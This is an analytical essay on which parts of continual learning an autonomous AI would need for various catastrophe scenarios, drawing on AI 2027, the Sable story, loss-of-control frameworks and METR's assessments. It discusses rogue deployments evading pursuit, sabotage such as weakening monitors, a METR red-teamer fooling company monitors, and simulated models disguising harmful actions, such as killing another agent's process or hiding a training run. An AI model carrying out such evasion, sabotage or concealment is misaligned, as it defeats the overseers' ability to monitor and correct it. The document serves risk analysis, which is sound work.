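# Which parts of continual learning dangerous autonomous AI would need

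## Continual learning and its four separable parts

Continual learning is the capacity of an AI system to gain lasting knowledge or ability while people use it, without losing what it could already do. Humans learn this way all their lives, but the language models behind today's AI agents mostly don't. Their developers train them before release, and conversations with users don't change them afterward. Researchers have worked on the problem for decades. People began debating it publicly in 2025, when several prominent people in AI named it as a main obstacle to building a machine that could do a whole human job.

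A related claim in discussions of AI safety is that an agent cannot run a long, unfamiliar and contested project by itself unless it can learn on the job, and that a catastrophe caused by autonomous AI would be such a project. Whether this is right depends largely on what "learning" means. Remembering what you did yesterday, knowing a new fact, getting better with practice and outwitting somebody who is trying to outwit you are different abilities, and an AI system could have one of them years before another.

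### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a huge network of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one influences the other. The weights start out random. During training, software adjusts them repeatedly until the network produces useful text, and a later phase uses human feedback to correct its behaviour. The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model. After that, a user who tells the model it did a good job does not change the weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026.

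While in use, a model works from a context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. This includes its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of its own actions. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. A model whose weights are frozen can still learn quickly from text in the window. For example, if a user rewrites the model's first four paragraphs, the fifth may come out the way the user likes. When the session ends, the window empties, and unless something saved the text, the next session starts with only the same weights.

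An agent is a model plus a scaffold, which is the software around the model. The scaffold gives the model instructions, runs the tools it requests (such as a browser or command line), starts helper agents and keeps notes in files. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, the scaffold has stored some text and put it back into the model's context window. Transformer compares this to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

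One reason developers don't just keep training a model after release is that users would abuse it. They could talk a model that updated on every conversation into almost anything. The older reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new can overwrite what it knew before. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and they disagree about how bad it still is. Transformer calls it no less inevitable in modern language models. Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, disagrees in Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, and he has a good argument: developers already train large models in several very different successive stages, which would not work if each stage wiped out the last. Models can often learn a new task from the text in their context window, and he thinks the weak spot is that nobody has a general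 method for carrying what they learned beyond that window.

### The argument from the missing ability

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, made the best-known case that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck for AI. By his own estimate, he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his production work, and he rated the models five out of ten at chores like tidying up transcripts. He blamed their inability to retain feedback rather than a lack of intelligence. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. However good the notes became, no student would learn to play from them. Patel had seen a similar problem in a coding agent that summarizes its history as it works. After summarizing, it would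 often undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with Patel about the bottleneck.

Patel argues in a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that developers can't realistically train in every skill beforehand. At a dinner, a biologist mentioned that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because nobody is going to build a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when every job involves a hundred such judgements a day and they change from one day to the next. Richard Sutton, a pioneer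 of reinforcement learning (training by reward), holds a more general version of this view, which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* calls the "big world hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

Patel was writing about usefulness and timelines. He did not conclude that frozen models are safe, and in the June essay he said that it still made a lot of sense to prepare for a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 (an AI far more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend). The safety argument takes his premises further than he did. An AI that tried to escape human control or seize resources would be starting a project of many months, in places its developers never simulated, against people who would improve their defences after the first attempt.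 It would make mistakes and, unlike a human conspirator, would be liable to repeat them instead of learning from them. It also could not rehearse. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, grants this last point in a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He expects that tens of thousands of copies, pooling their data and retraining on it, could learn most jobs faster than humans do. He makes an exception for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. If all of this holds, people can still misuse frozen agents, but the agents won't be catastrophically dangerous on their own until they can learn while they work.

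The argument depends heavily on judging AI by whether it can do a whole job. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, restates it this way: an AI that can only write text files to itself from session to session will not perform whole jobs as competently as a human. Even if that is true, a catastrophe may need only some of the abilities that go into a job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt in reply to the June essay. He thought that at most useful tasks, AI systems were held back by being bad agents or confused, rather than by an inability to learn on the job. He also saw the gap with humans as one of degree. Models were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples, but both were improving.

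Patel has since shortened his forecast. In November 2026 he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027, because AI systems will soon match the best human AI researchers and compress years of progress into one. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still maintained that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. But he no longer concludes from this that superintelligence is far off. In December 2025 he had found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's capacity to learn would discover how to build that capacity. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel,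 2026) that if superintelligence has not transformed the world by 2036, which he considered unlikely, his default technical explanation would be poor generalisation and unsolved continual learning.

### What counts, and where the changes go

The phrase "cannot learn on the job" is vague, so it helps to define continual learning. An agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates while in use. Its effectiveness is a matter of degree, and depends on how constantly it updates, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge and abilities from those updates, and how well it avoids catastrophically forgetting what it could do before.

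An agent that keeps a file of notes already counts as a continual learner if only the core is required. It is therefore false that AI has no continual learning, and sceptics must instead argue that agents are poor at it. Persistence is also a matter of degree. A lesson only has to last as long as it is useful, and a single session that ran for months could hold a lesson long enough to matter even if everything were erased at the end.

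An agent has five places where an update can go:

- the weights, if someone retrains the model on what happened in use;
- the context window, for as long as the session lasts or a summary of it carries over;
- memory banks, which are outside stores of notes or past episodes that the scaffold searches and copies from (some hold the model's internal activations instead of text);
- the scaffold itself, for instance a new rule about when to plan and when to act;
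- tools, such as a small program that the agent wrote for one job and keeps for the next.

An agent could store a trick of the trade in its weights, in a note or in a tool, so knowing where something is stored does not tell you what kind of thing the agent has learned. Neuroscientists divide human memory partly by content: memories of particular events depend on the hippocampus, general facts on the cortex, and procedures like long division on the basal ganglia and motor cortex. A division by content is more useful than one by location for working out what an agent could do with what it has learned.

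### The four parts and how to tell them apart

Durable memory is a record of an agent's own plans, actions and state that survives the end of a session. One test is to stop the agent halfway through a job, open a new session without telling it anything, and see whether it picks up at the right step. An agent that rereads its plan and carries on has durable memory, even if it has learned nothing about the world and works no better than before.

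Persistent knowledge consists of facts about the world that the system learned after training and can keep using. An evaluator can test for it by telling the agent about something that changed after its training, such as a company's spending rules, and weeks later giving it an unrelated job in which the new rule matters. The agent passes if it applies the rule without a reminder. An agent that has to search the web for the fact each time has not learned it, although having access to the fact is often just as good.

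Skill acquisition is lasting improvement at a kind of task through practice or feedback during use. Testers can measure it by comparing an agent's tenth attempt with its first, using fresh cases so that the agent can't simply repeat a stored answer. The agent may still do better only because it learned facts, such as where the files are. To control for this, testers can give a new copy of the agent every fact the practised one picked up. Any remaining gap in performance is skill. Skill and factual knowledge are harder to separate in practice, because agents can keep skill files, which are written instructions for a kind of task, and a good instruction is part fact and part know-how.

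Adaptation to opponents means changing strategy in response to people or systems that are themselves reacting to the agent. Testing it requires an opponent that reacts, such as a security team that closes whatever hole the agent used last, because steady improvement against a fixed defence shows only skill. A live defender blocks methods that have worked, so the test should measure whether the agent keeps finding new ones and still benefits from earlier rounds when a new session begins.

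Imagine a purchasing office where each new clerk has only one part of continual learning. The first has durable memory. She keeps a careful log and resumes every open order each morning exactly where she left it, but she asks for the spending limit every day, takes as long over her fortieth order as her first, and pays whatever the suppliers quote. The second knows the new limit and which supplier went bankrupt in the spring, but he can't remember what he was working on before lunch and has never got any faster. The third took an hour to draft his first order and now drafts a flawless one in five minutes, but he remembers none of last week's orders and has to be told the limit each time.

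The fourth case is harder to isolate. Suppose a naturally good haggler notices that a supplier has begun padding his quotes because she always asks for ten per cent off. She switches to collecting rival bids, and once he learns to match those, she starts waiting until the end of his quarter, when he needs the sale. She can do this while being hopeless at the paperwork and ignorant of the firm's rules, but she needs some trace of the earlier rounds, if only a hunch that this man pads his quotes. Adaptation that lasts from one meeting to the next always requires a little memory, so it is the part least likely to occur entirely alone.

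### How much of this exists in late 2026

*Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, listed insufficient adaptability among the main limitations of AI systems as of September 2025. Products have progressed since then, but unevenly. Companies now sell durable memory and persistent knowledge in the form of notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews agents' past sessions, extracts patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganises the stored memories, pooling lessons across agents. The legal-software company Harvey found that its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests once they remembered things like workarounds for particular file types. Since a completion rate cannot exceed 100%, the agents had previously been finishing at most about one job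 in six. A workaround for a file type is also closer to a fact than to a skill. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes another customer, who reports 97% fewer first-pass errors and credits the lessons that its agents distil from every session. A fresh copy of the agent given the same lessons might do equally well, and one would need to test that before calling the gain skill.

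Skill acquisition through the weights also exists, though the agent does not run the training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes retraining the company's model on users' reactions and shipping a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits survived in the users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Each cycle uses billions of tokens of interaction, and Cursor's staff decide what counts as a reward. This is very different from one agent getting better at one job by doing it for a week. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor presents any of these features as a way to adapt to opponents.

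### Whether notes and long contexts count

Some definitions of continual learning would exclude most of what the last two paragraphs describe. Transformer describes learning as, at its core, a model updating its weights, and says an agent with a database is only checking its notes. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, by nathom, uses a narrower definition that excludes even weight updates if a company makes them by training its next release on users' sessions.

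Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in his newsletter Interconnects that the problem Patel describes is one of systems rather than learning. If a model has enough relevant context and retrieves it well, he argued, the result will look indistinguishable from continual learning. Everything he had published in the newsletter came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing context window, but he had never tried giving it to a model. He also knew of nobody who had thoroughly digitised the context of their own job for a model to read. On this view, Patel's tools disappointed him because nobody had yet given such tools the context they needed. *Prosaic Continual Learning* likewise argues that context plus memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, and Kokotajlo has suggested that in-context learning, with the agent taking notes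 as it goes, may become a form of continual learning once it gets good enough.

Lampinen takes a middle position in Infinite Faculty. He writes that a combination of writing notes, retrieving them and occasionally training the model on them might be enough, but that a context window can hold only a limited number of notes. Experts also build new insights on old ones that have become second nature, rather than looking up the basics of their field each time. Language models still struggle with many interrelated ideas in the context window at once, so this kind of learning probably requires changes to the weights.

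For judging danger, the tests matter more than the dispute over the word. An agent that picks up its plan from a text file still counts as resuming it. How an agent stores information affects how much it can retain and whether its overseers can read that information, but those questions are separate from what the agent can do.

They do affect the starting point for any comparison. The baseline agent here is a frontier agent of late 2026 with frozen weights, a long context window, tools and written notes. The notes already give it a limited form of durable memory and persistent knowledge, and removing them would bias the comparison, since developers can readily add them. Adding a part to the baseline therefore means improving it from this limited form, or from almost nothing, to roughly what a competent employee has. Examples include a record of the work that is still accurate after months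 and still includes the reasons for each decision, or practice that reliably makes the tenth attempt better than the first. Cursor's five-hourly retraining falls outside the baseline because it changes the weights in response to use.

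## What published catastrophe scenarios require an AI to do

Whether the baseline agent lacks something essential depends on the catastrophe. Writers on AI risk use "catastrophe" to describe both a cyberattack that lasts a weekend and a process in which people gradually stop making their own decisions over many years. An agent that forgot everything each Monday could still carry out the cyberattack.

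### Five classes of scenario

Most published scenarios fall into one of five classes, which differ mainly in how long the AI has to keep operating and whether anybody is trying to stop it.

A short attack or act of misuse does its damage before defenders can organise a response. An agent may act alone or help a person who supplies the plan. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. Those models had frozen weights, and a person asking for such help could remember everything the task required.

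An agent that sabotages an AI developer from inside starts with an advantage, because the company has already given it computers, access to code and a reason to be there. The agent abuses that trust, for instance by weakening a monitor or hiding a flaw in the next model, which might take only a single well-placed edit.

A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. These agents have to find and keep their own computing power, and survive pursuit once people notice them.

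In runaway AI research, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and each generation speeds up work on the next until people can no longer follow or correct what is happening. The systems can do this on their developer's machines and with the developer's approval.

Humans could gradually lose influence even if no AI rebels. In this scenario, people hand over one decision after another to AI, because it is convenient or because their competitors are doing the same, and eventually they can't take the decisions back. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems work to undermine human control.

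The demands on learning are most obvious when an AI has to survive pursuit. In a rogue deployment, for example, copies of an agent might be running on computers without the owners' knowledge, working on a project that takes six months. In the second week, somebody notices an unexplained bill. A security team finds a few of the copies, shuts them down and studies how they got there. Later, other companies and a government join the search. The remaining copies have to keep track of their plan over hundreds of sessions. Some of the facts they rely on will change, much of the work of staying online will be unfamiliar to them, and the searchers will get better at finding them.

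### Learning in two well-known stories

A scenario can include an AI ability that the catastrophe doesn't depend on. One way to test for this is to remove the ability and see whether the catastrophe still follows.

In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo worked on, a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps training a model called Agent-2 on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks. Every day it replaces the weights with a newer version, trained on data that the previous day's version generated. By March 2027, three large datacentres full of Agent-2 copies are producing training data and two more are updating the weights. As with Cursor's retraining, the company runs the process. A copy of Agent-2 learns nothing from its own mistake unless OpenBrain puts that mistake into the training data.

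Its successor, Agent-3, stores its long-term memories as bundles of vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of text. Some of its memory banks are shared memory, which many copies of an agent read from and write to. One bank might serve all the agents at a company, and another all the agents that write programs.

The plot of AI 2027 would still work with much less continual learning than this. It depends on runaway AI research, which begins with the earlier Agent-1. That model is bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before, and AI 2027 likens it to a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management. Agent-1 can still double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Agent-2 triples it, and by then every human researcher is managing a team of AIs and can supply the continuity that the agents lack. Without the daily updates, OpenBrain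 could still train a new model every few months. The research would go more slowly, which would give people more time to notice that something was wrong, but it would head in the same direction.

AI 2027 treats Agent-3's memory as replaceable. If companies don't adopt this design, another development may play the same role in the story. Whether people can read the AI's reasoning matters more to the scenario. According to AI 2027, if the AIs that first automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, people will notice misaligned goals much more easily, and the story would be more optimistic and different in important ways.

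One passage in *AI 2027* comes close to the six-month example. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. *AI 2027* adds that how effectively it would pursue its goals "as weeks roll by is unknown and in doubt". It doesn't explain the doubt, but the story suggests a reason. An escaped Agent-2 would have its weights but not the two datacentres that had been updating them. Unless it could steal computing power on that scale, its weights would stay frozen from the day it escaped.

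The other well-known story is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, and humanity does not survive. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video retelling, quotes the book's description of Sable's humanlike long-term memory: "it can learn, and remember what it has learned." Sable also runs on 200,000 processors at once, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to 200,000 brains that share their memories and whatever they learn.

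Sable has other ways of making up for a missing memory. In one sixteen-hour run it thinks more than a trillion vectors. If each were worth one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think that many, so Sable could do a great deal of planning in a single session. Sable also knows that Galvanic will train it the next day on its answers to some mathematics problems, so it repeats the thoughts it wants its future copies to have, and the training will strengthen them.

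In its video retelling of the Sable story, AI in Context removed the AI's long-term memory, and the catastrophe still happened. The team did this for simplicity, and also replaced the 200,000-processor mind with many separate copies. They write that a risky scenario doesn't necessarily need major architectural breakthroughs, and that more capable versions of existing technology might be sufficient. But the retelling isn't a clean test of whether the story needs learning, because their Sable fine-tunes its own weights, which is a more direct kind of continual learning than anything they removed. The plot also only shows what its writers find believable, which is weaker evidence than an experiment.

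In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and they consider it entirely plausible that Sable would then have reached superintelligence easily. The story could then have jumped from the opening of Chapter 7 to the contents of Chapter 9, and it would have been about runaway research instead of an escaped AI building up its strength. Durable memory matters most while the escaped AI is building up its strength, a part of the story that the book could have left out.

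### What the formal lists leave out

In 2026, researchers published three lists of the abilities an AI would need for humans to lose control of it.

Bengio and colleagues give seven capabilities:

- agentic capabilities, such as acting autonomously and reaching long-term goals in spite of obstacles;
- deception;
- theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and want;
- situational awareness, the ability to use information about itself and its circumstances;
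- oversight evasion;
- persuasion;
- autonomous replication and adaptation.

The last item has "adaptation" in its name, but they define it as an AI's ability to create or maintain copies or variants of itself, which it could do without learning anything. They call the list non-exhaustive and say experts don't agree on what combination or level of capabilities an AI would need.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) identified the properties that published threat models of power-seeking AI rely on, then graded the evidence for each property in 19 recent studies. The eight properties are agency, autonomous replication, persuasion, self-preservation, situational awareness, strategic deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour) and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing an unintended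 goal that happened to work well in training). Three authors separately judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property and would carry over to real use, and disagreements were settled by majority vote. Overall, they rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the state of the evidence and is not a probability.

The list includes adaptation only as part of autonomous replication, which it divides into exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside server, and adaptation to its new environment. Only two of the studies tested replication, and their results conflicted.

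Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, made a list that they could turn into a number. It has 13 aspects in three groups, which they call factors. Misaligned motive covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, a bias towards AI interests, and sycophancy. Harm-enabling capability covers autonomy, cyber capability, and threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Monitoring evasion covers situational awareness, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), deception, persuasion and sabotage. The researchers measured these with 29 tasks, gave each model a score on each factor, and multiplied the three:

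loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Because the factors are multiplied, a model that scored zero on evasion would score zero overall, however capable and badly motivated it was. Multiplying also keeps the totals small, so a model that scored 0.5 on every factor would get only 0.125. The models that Huang and colleagues tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

To check whether the score predicts anything, the researchers ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases (20 scenarios with 20 variations each). A model failed a case if it completed the harmful objective and a second model, reading the record afterwards, didn't catch it. Across the 13 models, the score and the average failure rate had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because the sample is small, a standard 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. The correlation dropped to 0.57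 when the researchers compared individual models on individual scenarios. They also built each scenario by combining one aspect from each factor, so some agreement between the scenarios and the score is expected.

None of the three lists has an item for memory or learning. This doesn't show that an AI could do without them, because people listing what a task requires often leave out abilities that every human has. Some of the lists' broader items could include memory. An agent that forgot its plan every evening would not achieve "long-term goals in spite of obstacles", and Huang and colleagues define autonomy as *sustained* goal-directed action. Bengio and colleagues are more explicit in the text around their table, where they write that loss of control would likely require long autonomous operation, and that the agents of the time lost track of their progress on longer tasks and often could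 not adapt to unexpected obstacles.

The simulations also can't show which parts of continual learning a dangerous AI would need. In one of Huang and colleagues' cases, an agent on a crowded computer kills another agent's process to free up resources and passes this off as routine, all in one session. The monitor reads a finished record, so the agent never faces an opponent who changes tactics while it is working. The case therefore doesn't test memory across sessions or the ability to outwit people over many rounds. Learning appears in another group of scenarios, where models push their own capabilities past authorised limits. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, set up a training run on harmful data and made it look like ordinary maintenance. The researchers count this as misbehaviour but don't score the ability to learn.

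*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) does name learning as a possible cause of losing control of an AI. It uses a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control and can therefore find dangers even when every part works as designed. In the simplest version, a human controller sends commands to a system containing an AI and gets reports back. The paper examines what could go wrong in each part of this loop, and twice identifies changes in the AI "through online learning and AI model updates". Such changes can make the controller's understanding of the AI out of date, and can alter the AI's behaviour over time until the controller's commands no longer have the effect they should.

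Barrett and colleagues treat learning as one of many things that can cause people to lose control of an AI, along with deception and agency, so it could happen even if the AI doesn't learn. The sceptics say that an AI couldn't take control without learning. Barrett and colleagues also put ordinary model updates in the same category as learning, so a company that replaces one frozen model with another every few months could lose control too.

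### What METR found inside AI companies

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has studied the third class of scenario using real companies' agents. For a month from 16 February 2026, it assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to the models' raw reasoning and described how they used and monitored AI internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, given their abilities, their possible motives and the gaps in the companies' safeguards, but could not have made them highly robust.

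METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. On this evidence, an agent of early 2026 would fail the six-month example, at least once the search became serious.

METR also reported that the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or the ability to model adversaries. None of these three abilities is a form of memory. Modelling an adversary is related to adapting to one, but a chess player models the opponent by foreseeing a trap and adapts by playing differently in the next game after falling into it. A frozen model could in principle be good at all three if its developer's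 training had given it those abilities.

METR's finding only partly supports the sceptics. Frozen agents could not survive determined pursuit, as the sceptics would expect, but METR did not attribute this to an inability to learn. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months because capabilities were advancing rapidly, and did not say this would require a breakthrough in continual learning. The assessment is about nine months old. It relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, and they could redact information or withdraw without METR disclosing that they had done so.

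One of METR's exercises shows a weakness in agents' memory. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and managed to disable or fool the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors were not reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been. Unlike a human saboteur, who can remember a plan, the baseline agent has to keep a long plan in text, which a company running the agent may be able to inspect. Fugitive agents on other people's computers would have more privacy, at least until searchers captured a copy along with its notes.

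### Taking over without continual learning

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that the absence of continual learning would keep people safe. He thinks that even if nobody achieved it, not even in the weak form of an unlimited context window, AI would probably still be enough for an industrial explosion that builds more than 400 terawatts of datacentres by 2050. That is around 300 times the electricity-generating capacity of the United States. In his scenario, the AI systems would be in an excellent position to take over even before the growth became extreme. The takeover might be mostly peaceful, with people gradually losing influence until they were permanently disempowered or extinct.

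In Nesov's scenario, people give the AIs their position because they want the work done, so the AIs never have to hide and can skip everything that makes the six-month example hard. By the time anyone wanted to stop them, too much might depend on them. Barrett and colleagues describe the same problem on a smaller scale, in which operators see that they should take an AI system offline but don't, because their revenue or a critical service relies on it.

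The weak point in Nesov's argument is its first step, which assumes that frozen AI could become competent enough to run a vast industrial build-up. Patel's argument implies that it couldn't. If Patel is right, frozen AI will never do most of the world's work, and people will keep the positions that matter. If training and large numbers of copies can make up for the missing ability to learn, the safety argument is much weaker, because an AI that people already rely on for everything doesn't need to win a long fight against them. The disagreement about danger therefore comes mainly from a disagreement about how useful frozen AI can become.

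He sees risk in continual learning. He finds it somewhat plausible that people could keep frozen models relatively aligned even as industry grew enormously. He is much less hopeful about AI that learns deep new skills by changing its weights, because he thinks this would probably be enough for AI to start redesigning its own architecture. He also suspects that the weak form of continual learning, which looks harmless, could lead step by step to this strong form.

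### Which scenarios need which part

The four parts of continual learning differ greatly in importance across the five classes. In the table, "required" means the baseline agent would probably fail without a better version of that part, however capable it was in other ways. "Helpful" means the agent could succeed without a better version, but having one would improve its chances or speed it up. "Unnecessary" means a better version would make little difference. These ratings are judgements about the logic of each scenario, since nobody has run experiments to test them.

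Only two cells are marked "required", both for the rogue deployment, and both are open to objection. Written notes may not be enough to carry a plan through six months, because errors and omissions build up over hundreds of sessions and a rogue deployment has no manager to correct them. Good notes might still suffice, particularly if the deployment stayed small and simple. Adaptation is marked "required" because the searchers have six months to study what they find, and agents that keep using the same hiding place will lose it. Agents might get by without adapting if they found somewhere to run that the searchers could not reach, or if they were too fast. In *AI 2027*, thousands of copies of Agent-2 can look for weaknesses and exploit them faster than defenders can respond, but speed helps most in an attack, when the agent chooses the moment.

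Runaway research is the class where rating skill acquisition only "helpful" could be too weak. If Patel was right to doubt that frozen agents could discover how to build continual learning, their research would eventually stall and skill acquisition would be "required". The case for "helpful" is that a research company can do the learning for its agents by keeping their results and training the next model on them, whereas fugitive agents have no company to do this.

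| Scenario class | Durable memory | Persistent knowledge | Skill acquisition | Adaptation to opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack or act of misuse | Unnecessary: the work fits into a few sessions, or a person keeps the plan | Helpful: recent facts about the target matter, but the agent can look them up | Unnecessary: the skill comes from training before release, and there is little time to practise | Unnecessary: the damage is done before defenders change anything |
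| Sabotage inside an AI developer | Helpful: one edit may be enough, but a long campaign needs a consistent cover story | Helpful: the agent benefits from knowing the company's systems, though it can read much of this in files | Unnecessary: the agent's ordinary work already uses the same skills, and practising sabotage risks discovery | Helpful: staff may change their monitoring during a long campaign, but a single act gives them no warning |
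| Rogue deployment that must survive six months of pursuit | Required: the plan, the state of each copy and the reasons for past decisions must stay accurate for months | Helpful: rules and prices change, but the agents can search for them again | Helpful: practice reduces mistakes in unfamiliar work, though well-trained copies may start out good enough | Required: searchers close the routes they discover, so methods that worked in the first month stop working |
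| Runaway AI research | Helpful: long projects need continuity, but managers and shared code can provide it | Helpful: new results must reach the next experiment, and papers, code or retraining can carry them | Helpful: it speeds up research, but the developer can train a better successor instead | Unnecessary: an experiment doesn't try to outwit the researcher |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Helpful: people hand more work to an assistant that remembers it, but institutions keep their own records | Helpful: up-to-date AI is easier to rely on, but search provides much of the benefit | Helpful: AI that improves on the job can replace people in more roles, and sooner | Unnecessary: people give up the decisions willingly |

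## Durable memory that carries plans across sessions

The baseline agent can already leave itself a note when a session ends. On a six-month project it would do this hundreds of times, and in each new session it would know only what its notes contained about the earlier ones. Better durable memory would preserve more of the plan at each handover, so its value to a dangerous agent depends on how much today's agents lose.

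### How a note becomes an action

Memory works in a cycle. An agent writes a note, the system condenses it with older material, a later session retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's computers decides on Monday to replace a server, but learns that it must wait until the payroll run finishes on Thursday. The plan could go wrong at any of the four steps.

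The agent may write a bad note. "Replace the server on Thursday" leaves out the payroll run, so the next session will replace the server even if payroll is late. *Prosaic Continual Learning* explains why good notes are hard to write. A fresh copy will have only the weights, so the agent has to work out what it learned in the current session and then guess how the copy will understand the note.

Condensing notes may remove more information. A system can overwrite earlier records when it merges notes or settles conflicts between them, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026). The agent's note might end up as "server replacement planned".

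Even if the note survives intact, the next session may not find it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps an index of its notes, and DevTools Summary's *Claude Code Now Remembers What It Learns Across Sessions* reports that the first 200 lines of the index load into every new session. The agent has to look up anything else. As a store grows, an old note can sink in the search rankings until the system stops returning it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting". Searches also favour notes that resemble the request. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a hotel. The search finds notes that match the request but misses the one about the user's wheelchair, and the agent books a hotel that the user can't use.

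Finally, the agent may ignore information that is already in its context window. Chen and Paracha tested whether agents followed a preference that a user had stated earlier in a conversation. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, followed the preference 3.3% of the time when it had the whole conversation in its context window. It did so 60.5% of the time with the researchers' own memory system, which puts a short profile of the user into the window.

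### What compaction loses

An agent also needs memory within a single long job, because its context window fills up. The usual remedy is compaction. As *Slipstream* (2026) describes it, the agent pauses while a language model summarises the text in the window, then continues with the summary in place of that text. After compaction, the agent is in much the same position as one starting a new session from its notes, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats the two as the same operation.

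*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that the summary has 90–99% fewer tokens than the text it replaces, with no guarantee that the model would keep the same information if it ran again. Some systems compact at fixed intervals. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that this can erase information the agent needs for its current step. Other systems wait until the context window is nearly full, and by then outdated or mistaken text has been misleading the agent for some time.

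Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, measured how much worse agents perform when the older part of their history is summarised or dropped. They ran agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 168 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. The agents succeeded in 84.1% of runs when they kept the full history, 76.8% when the same model summarised the older part, and 53.2% when the system dropped it. The gap between full history and summaries was wider on the hardest tasks. Agents with the full history solved 63.5% of those in all three runs, compared with 39.7% for agents with summaries.

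Much of the damage came from what the summaries added. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen traced, the agent went wrong by carrying out a specific entry in a summary. In 25 of those 29, the data the apps had returned either didn't support the entry or contradicted it. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary turned this into a reminder to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title on it.

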